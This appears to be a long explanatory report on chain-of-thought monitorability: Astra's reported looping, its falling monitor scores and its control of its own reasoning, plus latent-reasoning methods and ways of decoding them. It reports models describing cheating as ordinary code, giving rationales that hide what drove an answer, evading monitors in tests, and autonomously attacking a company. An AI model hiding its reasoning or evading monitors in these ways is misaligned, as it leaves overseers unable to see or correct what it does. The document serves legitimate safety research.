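The technology news site The Information published the report, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. According to Hashim, the source described a technique called recurrent depth, also called looping, which can get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. Kahn (2026) adds in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI used it for only part of the network.

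Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, reminded Kahn of an incident in July, when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

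Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that the depth of the "computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4 (2023). He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He did not deny the looping. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report changes of this kind.

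The reply reassured some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but he then wrote that the design seemed to add only a little opaque serial depth.

Outsiders still know little about Astra's design. A week after the launch, Raschka (2026) wrote of "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

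### What "within a factor of two" allows

OpenAI never published GPT-4's design, so putting a number on Pachocki's comparison requires an outside estimate. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) estimate that leading models have around 100 layers, about the same as GPT-3 had six years earlier. A 100-layer transformer with the reference model's width and text length has an NLS depth of 100 × 86 = 8,600. Doubling that gives 17,200, which is close to the depth of the deepest open reasoning models and about half the 34,000 that Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised to find in a closed model. If GPT-4 was typical, Astra has roughly as much room for unwritten steps as some open models.

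However, the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show how Astra differs from Sol, which is what matters for explaining a drop between those two models. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

It is also unclear whether Pachocki was counting the steps for a single token. If he was, a model whose loops share a cache could stay within the limit while its longest chain of unwritten steps grew with every token. Nothing published suggests that Astra works this way, but his figure alone does not rule it out.

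Developers have a reason to increase computational depth. Vegesna and Dahal found that greater depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at a small scale (10²⁰ operations), and they project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶. The projection is uncertain because it covers a millionfold increase in scale, but even half that gain would be hard for a company to ignore.

### The drop in monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, scored with g-mean². OpenAI compared a monitor given only the chain of thought, one given only actions and answers, and one given everything. Astra scored lower than Sol with the chain-of-thought monitor at most lengths of reasoning. It also scored lower with the monitor given everything, but higher with the one given only actions and answers.

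Most of the drop in the chain-of-thought scores comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so they leave out evidence that the monitor needs. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. That comparison makes Astra look somewhat easier to monitor than it is in practice, because users choose a level of reasoning effort rather than a number of tokens. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

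In two environments, Astra remained harder to monitor even at longer matched lengths. One of them pairs a health question with the patient's own opinion. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gives a rationale that appears independent of it. The small model in the thyroid experiment similarly used the patient's sex without mentioning it. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, which makes deliberate concealment unlikely.

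The monitor also missed more of Astra's cheating because of how Astra described it. On impossible programming tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modular code, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

### How much Astra can do without writing

A model may write out less of its reasoning because it can solve more problems without doing so. When OpenAI stopped Astra from reasoning in text, Astra could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks that required an immediate number and so left no room for working in the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before its release, estimated its no-CoT time horizon on mathematics at about 30 minutes, roughly ten times the previous level. This means that, without written reasoning, Astra would solve about half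 of the problems that take a person 30 minutes. AISI cautioned that it had limited time for testing and that Astra's training data may have contained some of the problems, which would inflate the figure.

A second estimate comes from the researchers who estimated GPT-5.5's time horizon at three minutes in June. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026), they ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from the same suite. They had trouble getting a figure because the tasks were too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks.

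This matters because of how researchers calculate a time horizon. They fit a curve to the chance p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + a ln t

At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t at which ln t = −b/a. If a model fails few of the long tasks, a is close to zero, and a small error in b can move the horizon by hours. The researchers tried several ways to avoid this problem, using the 31 benchmarks that require a short answer.

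| Benchmarks included | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31, as they are | 2.5 hours |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary ones with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all failed | 19 minutes |
| Only those on which Astra's results varied | 9 minutes |

The imaginary benchmarks are reasonable, since Astra already fails many short logic puzzles and would presumably fail much longer ones. But the estimate depends on how many the researchers invent. With a single imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks, the median estimate is 1.6 hours. With twenty, whose tasks start at one hour, it is 13 minutes. The researchers think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. In June, their median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

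The horizon for 80% success is much steadier, at 60 seconds without the imaginary benchmarks and 90 seconds with them. Astra can therefore do some long tasks in its latent states, but unreliably, which would hurt a plan with many steps that each have to succeed.

The raw scores need no curve. These are some of the percentages of correct answers without written reasoning:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
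|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract grid puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from a new prompt that told Astra to answer from immediate recall. GPT-5.5 did not get this prompt, but the researchers doubt that the difference affects their analysis.

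Astra could have passed the lookup test without looping. It handled chains of up to ten lookups without an error. Although each lookup depends on the one before it, a network can merge neighbouring lookups in pairs, as the parallel scan merges updates, so ten lookups need only about four rounds. An ordinary transformer of 100 layers has more than enough layers for that.

The evidence from filler text is equally ambiguous. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by another 12 percentage points when the researchers added 500 counting tokens after each question. Loops with a shared cache could produce such a gain, but Baherwani and colleagues saw similar gains in a range of other models, so the result does not distinguish Astra from them.

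### Control over the chain of thought

Monitoring also depends on the model being unable to rewrite its reasoning at will. OpenAI calls the ability to do this CoT controllability. Its March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on ordinary benchmark questions with an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. Their reasoning often mentioned that they were breaking the rule, but they kept breaking it.

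Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both reduced that control. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the control score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. This suggested that training models to reason well would also keep their reasoning honest, or at least hard to fake.

Astra reversed the pattern, following the instruction in 60.9% of cases among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because long ones are harder to control, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from March. More surprisingly, Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning.

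Two of OpenAI's examples show that the score mixes different abilities. For a physics question, Astra wrote a correct derivation in alternating capital and lowercase letters, so it was still reasoning in text while controlling the form. For a trivia question, Astra was told to think about anything else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, which required the ability to answer without reasoning but little control over reasoning.

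Greater no-CoT capability would explain the trivia example but not the physics one, and Astra's scores rose for all eight types of instruction. OpenAI found that the two abilities rose together, but it has only a few generations of models to compare, and almost everything about them improved at the same time.

Astra can control the form of its reasoning, but OpenAI found no evidence that it can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text.

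### OpenAI's account of the causes

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not account for the rise in controllability. It was also fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. The statement about architecture covers only controllability, though readers have sometimes applied it to the whole decline in monitoring. More depth would be expected to first affect what the model can do without a chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, made the broader claim on social media, attributing the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than architecture.

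*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published three days after the launch, gives three reasons that together made monitoring harder. Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, they now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary between them and the reasoning developers try to leave unsupervised.

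OpenAI followed this with a study on 10 November. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by models. They used no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as stand-ins for monitorability, and the causes divided between them:

| What changed | Effect |
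|---|---|
| Lower perplexity in the base model | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some architectural changes | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

The explanations are largely compatible. Pretraining and architecture weaken the argument that a model must write down its reasoning to solve hard problems, while reinforcement learning and model-written text weaken the assumption that it writes that reasoning in a natural way.

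The study also qualifies OpenAI's September position, since OpenAI now lists architecture among the things that improve unwritten reasoning. This doesn't contradict the system card, but it makes it harder to maintain that architecture is irrelevant.

Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, and a model with either ability won't necessarily use it. They still conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

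### Better pretraining

Perplexity, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, depends on the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Pretraining consists of lowering perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss.

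Ordinary pretraining should build up unwritten reasoning because the model has to predict each token in a single forward pass and cannot write notes first. When a textbook prints "(17 × 6 + 48) ÷ 5 = 30" without the working, the model predicts the 30 better if it can compute it in one pass. Human writing often skips steps like these, so pretraining rewards a model for working them out without writing them down.

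draganover collected evidence that base models with lower perplexity reliably go on to have greater no-CoT capability. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, puts the number of open-weight models in the comparison at 25. It also gives the post's estimate for an internal OpenAI model, a no-CoT horizon of 25 minutes with a range of 15 to 50, and a projection of an hour by 2027.

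A model can get better at unwritten reasoning without any added depth if better training makes use of underused layers or stores more intermediate results in the weights. Astra also improved in nearly everything else. Raschka reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that includes logic puzzles, compared with 7.8% for Sol. Some improvement in unwritten reasoning was to be expected from a general improvement of that size.

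If pretraining is the main cause, a rule against looping would not stop the decline in monitorability. The rule would still limit how many dependent steps a model can take between tokens, but ordinary models would keep getting closer to that limit.

### What looping may have added

If better prediction fully explained Astra's ability to reason without a written chain of thought, Astra should fall on the same line as earlier models on a plot of that ability against perplexity. It does fall on OpenAI's line, but OpenAI included Astra when fitting it. According to Barlark, draganover refitted the line using only earlier models and found Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was about 8 standard deviations above the line on another.

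This is the best public evidence that something other than perplexity contributed, and extra depth is an obvious candidate, but it is weak evidence for looping in particular. The number of standard deviations depends on how closely a limited set of earlier models happened to follow a straight line. If the true relation curves upwards, a much better model will lie far above the line whatever its architecture. Astra could also lie above the line because its training data contained test questions, or because later training made it better at answering immediately.

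This comparison could also understate the effect of looping. A deeper network usually predicts text better, so part of looping's contribution would show up as lower perplexity and move Astra along the line instead of above it. Some of the improvement that OpenAI credits to pretraining may therefore also be due to the loops.

Experiments on small looped models offer little help here, because neither Ouro nor Huginn comes close to Astra in size or training.

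I think these results mean that better pretraining probably explains a large part of Astra's silent reasoning and that looping may have added to it, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

### Reinforcement learning and model-written text

The reversal in controllability needs a different explanation, because the March results showed the opposite effect. The type of training may account for it. OLMo-3-7B was rewarded only for final answers to mathematics problems, so nothing encouraged it to follow instructions about its style of reasoning. A model like Astra also works with tools, other agents and people, and it has to follow detailed instructions in much of what it writes. It could learn to shape all its text on request, including its chain of thought, even though nobody grades the chain of thought. This fits Pachocki's remark about a blurred boundary, but it remains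 a hypothesis.

Training on text written by earlier models could have a similar effect. When a model learns to reason by imitating finished examples, its chain of thought becomes another kind of document it learns to produce. Developers also tend to select tidy examples, which would put indirect pressure on the reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's denial covers only direct grading, so it doesn't rule out either of these routes.

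Unlike looping, these causes leave NLS depth unchanged, so a depth calculation would not detect them.

### Training data about monitoring

Another suggestion is that Astra learned about monitoring from its training data. The web now contains much discussion of companies reading chains of thought, including research papers and accounts of models that monitors caught misbehaving. A model trained on this material might learn that its reasoning is monitored and write less of what monitors look for.

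The evidence for this is only indirect. In the March study, telling models that someone was monitoring them slightly increased their control over the chain of thought. Astra's remaining weakness on destructive actions also fits. The results on the health questions fit badly, since Astra's answers were more open about the patient's opinion than Sol's. A general tendency to reason briefly and then write a good answer explains that result better than concealment does.

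A developer could test the idea by training a second model without discussions of monitoring in its pretraining data and comparing it with the original. This would be expensive at Astra's scale, but an experiment with smaller models might show whether there is any effect.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can show that Astra reasons better without writing out its steps, but they have little way to find out why. To separate the causes, they would need models that differ in only one respect, but companies change the data, the architecture and the later training together. They would also need Astra's base model, its perplexity on a common set of texts and its number of loops.

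Even basic measurements are difficult. OpenAI has no plans to offer a setting that switches Astra's reasoning off, so the researchers who estimated its time horizon relied on a low-effort setting and a prompt, which happened to work. Apollo, an outside evaluator, had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish, covering the quality of the reasoning and how much it helps a monitor. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four.

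Later results give no sign that Astra was an exception. Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors in tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better still in some of them, according to the system card reviewed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If that is happening across companies whose models have different designs, looping cannot be the whole explanation.

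The most direct test of looping would be for OpenAI to run Astra with one loop fewer and measure how much no-CoT capability it loses, which would take fairly little compute. The result would need careful interpretation, because Astra may never have been trained to run that way. Training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, would avoid that problem and show how much unwritten reasoning the loops add.

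## Continuous latent thought

Every looped model still chooses a word after its loops finish. Models that use continuous latent thought, the clearest example of neuralese, skip this choice while they reason. They pass a vector from each step to the next, and the number of steps can grow as it can in a written chain of thought.

### How COCONUT works

The best-known method is COCONUT, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, developed it at Meta using GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million weights. It answers a question in four steps:

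1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that switches it to latent mode.
2. It runs a forward pass and takes the vector at the top of the stack. It does not convert this vector into scores for words, but uses it directly as the next input.
3. It repeats this for a fixed number of passes. Hao and colleagues call each vector a continuous thought and used six of them for school mathematics problems.
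4. Another marker switches the model back, and it writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

If hₜ is the top vector at position t, and e(x) is the vector of the token x that an ordinary model would choose there, the next input is

e(x) in an ordinary model, or hₜ in COCONUT

In the toy problem, the vector that holds 150 would go directly back into layer 1, and two more layers would divide it by 5. A looped transformer does the same within a single token, but in COCONUT each thought has its own position in the sequence and leaves its own keys and values in the cache.

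One thought in the reference model could hold 131,072 bits at 16 bits per number, compared with about 17 bits for a written token. A model may use only a small part of that capacity.

### Replacing written steps in stages

GPT-2 cannot do anything useful with its own top vectors at first. Hao and colleagues therefore trained it on written solutions and removed the steps one at a time. Suppose someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the question is how long this takes. With two thoughts per removed step, training goes as follows:

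| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | 6 thoughts |

Training scores the model only on the text that comes after the thoughts. No thought has its own target, so the first two only have to help the model predict that text and don't have to contain "10 × 3 = 30".

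This works because error signals can travel backwards through the thoughts. Leaving aside the extra routes through attention, the effect of the first thought on the final error is a product of simpler effects:

∂error/∂h₁ = ∂error/∂h₆ × ∂h₆/∂h₅ × … × ∂h₂/∂h₁

Each factor exists because a small change in one thought causes a small change in the next. Sampling a word would break this chain of small changes. In COCONUT, training can adjust the first thought based on how it affects the answer five thoughts later, so the thoughts can take whatever form works best.

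The method is hard to train. A training example with n thoughts needs n + 1 passes in sequence, whereas an ordinary transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Reinforcement learning is also awkward, because it has to try different lines of reasoning and reward the ones that succeed. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that COCONUT produces the same thoughts every time it sees the same question, which leaves no alternatives to compare.

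### The original results and later tests

Hao and colleagues tested COCONUT on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles use invented categories, as in "every grimpus is a rorpus", and ask which category something belongs to. ProsQA has more dead ends than ProntoQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
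| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Immediate answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| COCONUT | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| COCONUT, trained without stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Same stages, filler tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

The result on ProsQA attracted the most attention because COCONUT beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues suggested that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can search many paths together. In one puzzle, when they made the model continue in words after a single thought, the most probable next category was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on a different branch that the model had apparently kept open.

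But this explanation is doubtful, because a model trained in the same stages without any thoughts still scored 95.5% on ProsQA (last row of the table). The thoughts made a clear difference only on GSM8K.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) retrained COCONUT and a related method, CODI, on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, then cut the reasoning short after zero to five of the six thoughts. On both sets of logic puzzles, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. On GSM8K, all the latent models needed at least some of their thoughts.

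They also trained single models that could answer immediately, reason in text or reason in continuous thoughts, so that all three modes had the same training data. In these models, COCONUT's thoughts gave no advantage over immediate answers on the logic puzzles. On GSM8K, their accuracy was within one percentage point of immediate answers, while written reasoning did better by 19 points with GPT-2 and 29 with Llama.

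CODI is a stronger method than COCONUT. It trains one model both to write out its reasoning and to reason in continuous thoughts, and it pushes the model's latent state just before the answer to be similar in both cases. Among the models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained for a single mode, CODI on Llama solved 56.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 59.4% for written reasoning and 35.7% for COCONUT.

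### Soft thinking

COCONUT needs special training partly because a model's top vectors may look nothing like its usual inputs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, note that this mismatch is worse in models with more than about 7 billion weights, which usually have separate tables for turning tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. Their method avoids the problem by blending the vectors of real words. If the model gives word k a probability of pₖ, the next input is

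p₁e(1) + p₂e(2) + p₃e(3) + …

If a model gives "so" a 60% probability and "but" a 40% probability, its next input is a mix of 60% "so" and 40% "but". The software drops unlikely words before mixing. It also ends the reasoning once the model has given its next word a very high probability for several steps, because models can start to repeat themselves after many inputs unlike any in their training.

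The method needs no training, so Zhang and colleagues could use it on models much larger than GPT-2. With QwQ-32B, it raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 83.8% to 86.3% and shortened the reasoning by 11.6%.

Wu and colleagues ran the published code on eight benchmarks and did not find this gain. They found a small gain when they added random noise to the weights of the blend.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Soft thinking | Soft thinking with noise |
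|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

The two groups used different sets of benchmarks, but their results differ even on the ones they share. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the DeepSeek model scored 76.7% with soft thinking in one study and 62.0% in the other. The competition has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than three points. Wu and colleagues averaged 32 runs, so their figure is more reliable.

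The results were poor because the model in effect always followed the most likely word in the blend, which tends to produce dull and repetitive reasoning. After a blended input, its next prediction was nearly identical to the one it would have made from that word alone. In tests with blends of 60% one word and 40% another, the logit lens showed both continuations in the first two or three layers, and then the weaker one faded.

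Zhang and colleagues report that the reasoning remains easy to read if one prints the most likely word at each step. The findings of Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model makes little use of the rest of the blend. Training could change that, because the noise gives reinforcement learning different lines of reasoning to compare. If a developer rewarded a model for making better use of the blends, the printed words might leave out much more of its reasoning.

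### Abstract chain of thought

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes models developed at IBM that still choose tokens as they reason, but use 64 new tokens instead of words. These tokens have no meaning at the start of training. A reader sees a string of labels such as "C AE F A BB D", followed by an answer in ordinary language.

The model learns to use the new tokens in two phases. During the warm-up, it receives a question, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. The new tokens can attend to the written solution, but the answer can attend only to the question and the new tokens, so anything useful in the solution has to pass through the new tokens. The model is then trained to produce these tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, the second phase uses reinforcement learning to reward token strings that lead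 to good answers.

The table compares two versions of Qwen3-8B that had similar training, one using the method and the other reasoning in words. The token counts include the answer.

| Test | Words: score | Words: tokens | New tokens: score | New tokens: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
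| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the model used 11.6 times fewer tokens and lost less than two points. On AIME, it used an average of 3,438 tokens. At least 3,300 of these were ordinary text in the answer, because a string could contain at most 128 new tokens. The model therefore still seems to have done most of its working in words on the hardest problems.

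The order of the new tokens matters somewhat. Shuffling them reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the original model's 82.4% before any of this training. Ramji and colleagues also found that a few tokens became very common and most stayed rare, as with words in natural languages. They suggest that monitors could study strings of these tokens, but they have not tried to translate them.

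Someone trying to translate these tokens would have some advantages that COCONUT does not offer. Each token is one of 64 and carries at most 6 bits, so a whole string carries at most 768 bits. Researchers can count the tokens, swap one for another and compare the strings for thousands of questions. However, later tokens can also use the cached latent states above each earlier token, so a complete dictionary of the 64 tokens would not reveal everything the model had computed.

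### The full-bandwidth transformer

The full-bandwidth transformer continues to write ordinary words. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, gave it a second channel that runs alongside the text. At each step, the model chooses a token as usual, and then it combines that token's vector e with the top vector h from the previous step:

next input = (A h) ⊙ σ(B e)

A and B are tables of learned weights, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The latent state supplies the content, and the chosen word determines how much of each component is kept. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

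A reader sees a normal chain of thought, but the model no longer has to write down the intermediate results it uses in later steps. The toy model could write a dot, pass the 150 forward alongside it, and finish the division while computing the next token.

Wang, Cai and colleagues also found a way to train such a model on all tokens in parallel instead of one at a time. The model processes the whole text several times, and in each pass every token receives the top vector that the token before it had in the previous pass. The vectors stopped changing within three passes, and most of the training used only one. But models that never trained with three passes became unstable when the feedback ran for longer.

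They trained models with about 1 billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the models scored as follows on GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 400 billion tokens | 68.4% |
| Ordinary transformer, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1% |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens, feedback switched off | 68.1% |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on while answering | 70.7% |
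| Full-bandwidth, feedback on while reading the question too | 73.1% |

This full-bandwidth model used 1.5 times as much training compute as an ordinary one would need for the same text, but it did better on this test than an ordinary model trained on 2.5 times as much text. On HumanEval, a programming test, the larger ordinary model still scored higher, 50.0% to 48.8%.

Before instruction training, the model often wrote shorter reasoning with the feedback on, as would be expected if it did part of its reasoning in the vectors. The effect was weaker after instruction training. Wang, Cai and colleagues suspect this is because the training examples came from models that reason entirely in text, and that training the model on its own solutions might keep the reasoning short. They list among the method's limitations that it makes the model harder to monitor.

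Other groups are working on similar designs. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a model that passes on a state built from its scores for all possible next words. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) places latent thoughts between written tokens. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds feedback to models that have already finished pretraining. Each design trains with repeated parallel passes or aims to work at pretraining scale, which removes one of COCONUT's main drawbacks.

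### Depth without a limit

Each latent thought adds a full pass through the model to the longest unwritten path. Writing a thousand tokens doesn't lengthen that path in the reference model, but a thousand latent thoughts add 5.16 million steps to it.

By the same arithmetic, the original COCONUT seems harmless. Redwood's approximation gives GPT-2 an NLS depth of about 12 × 67 = 804. Six thoughts and the pass that begins the answer bring the total to 7 × 804 = 5,628, about the same as the reference model's depth without any thoughts. The concern is that a developer could use thousands of thoughts in a much larger model.

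| Reasoning in the reference model | Passed from step to step | NLS depth after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | A word | 5,160 |
| COCONUT | A vector | About 5.16 million |
| Soft thinking | A blend of words | About 5.16 million |
| Abstract chain of thought | One of 64 new tokens | About 5.16 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | A word and a vector | About 5.16 million |

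Wang, Cai and colleagues write that their design adds no depth when the model generates text, which seems to contradict the last row. They are counting the depth of the whole computation, and an ordinary model also runs one full pass for every token. Opaque serial depth normally restarts at each written word, but it doesn't in the full-bandwidth transformer, which always has a path around the words.

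The measure does not distinguish between four very different designs. A COCONUT thought can hold about 20,000 times as much information as one of IBM's new tokens, and soft thinking without further training behaves almost like ordinary text.

It can also greatly overstate the length of the chain a trained model uses. Wang, Cai and colleagues tried to reconstruct a model's cache from the text alone for four solutions averaging 420 tokens. After three parallel passes, the keys and values were off by about 1.2%, compared with about 1% from rounding alone, and the predicted next token was the same 99.88% of the time. A computation three passes deep therefore nearly reproduces the model's state, however many tokens the model has written. In the reference model, three passes would be 15,480 steps.

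That is reassuring about this model, which apparently did not use the feedback to build long chains of unwritten reasoning. But it was trained to predict ordinary text, with at most three passes. Reinforcement learning on hard problems could reward longer chains, and the architecture would allow them.

### Decoding the thoughts

Researchers can still convert a COCONUT thought into scores for words and look at the most likely words, although the model never uses these scores. Hao and colleagues found that the first thought often matched an intermediate result in the calculation.

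Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked this on a whole test set. They listed the ten most likely words for each thought and searched the lists for the steps of a known correct solution, in an order that would work. For the crossword and sudoku problem, they found 30, then 40, then 70. When the models answered correctly, the search found a complete solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. It found solutions to other problems in the same lists only 2% to 8% of the time, so most of the matches were not due to chance.

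The higher figures depend on letting the search take numbers from the question as well as from the thoughts. When the search could take numbers only from the thoughts, the best model's figure fell from 93% to 65%, and the others fell to between 8% and 17%. In most cases the thoughts contained the results of steps, and the researchers had to fill in where those results came from.

A monitor would not have the correct solution to compare with, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to work out the steps from the thoughts alone. If a thought gives 30 and the question contains 3 and 10, the model may have multiplied them. To check, they changed the 3 and looked at whether the 30 changed to match. They made three changes like this for every step. For COCONUT on GPT-2, every step passed at least one of the three checks in 93% of correct answers, and all three in 67%.

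This approach's success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower on wrong answers. That is a serious weakness for monitoring, which matters most when something has gone wrong. The approach also requires problems in which each step is a simple sum. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that finding a solution in the thoughts does not prove that the model used it. Other researchers have supplied some evidence that it does, by copying CODI's thoughts from one problem to another and showing that they can store intermediate results.

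### Monitoring without written reasoning

A monitor may not need to reconstruct the reasoning if it has another way to detect the behaviour it is looking for. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered immediately, one used CODI, and one used SIM-CoT, which is CODI with an added decoder that learns to turn each thought into the written step it replaced.

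As in the tests on Ouro, the prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess. A model counted as relying on this hint if it gave the right answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. An incorrect hint would have made the monitor's task too easy, because the models would rarely have reached that wrong answer without it.

The published CODI model was unsuitable for this test because its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models to use hints and saved versions that relied on hints to different degrees.

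Each score below is the chance that a monitor rates a random case of hint use as more suspicious than a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. "New" means the monitor had trained on a different set of problems. The scores for familiar problems are Ferreira and colleagues' scores on new problems minus the changes they report.

| Model and what the monitor used | Mathematics | New mathematics | Everyday questions | New everyday questions |
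|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning: the text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: a probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: the answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
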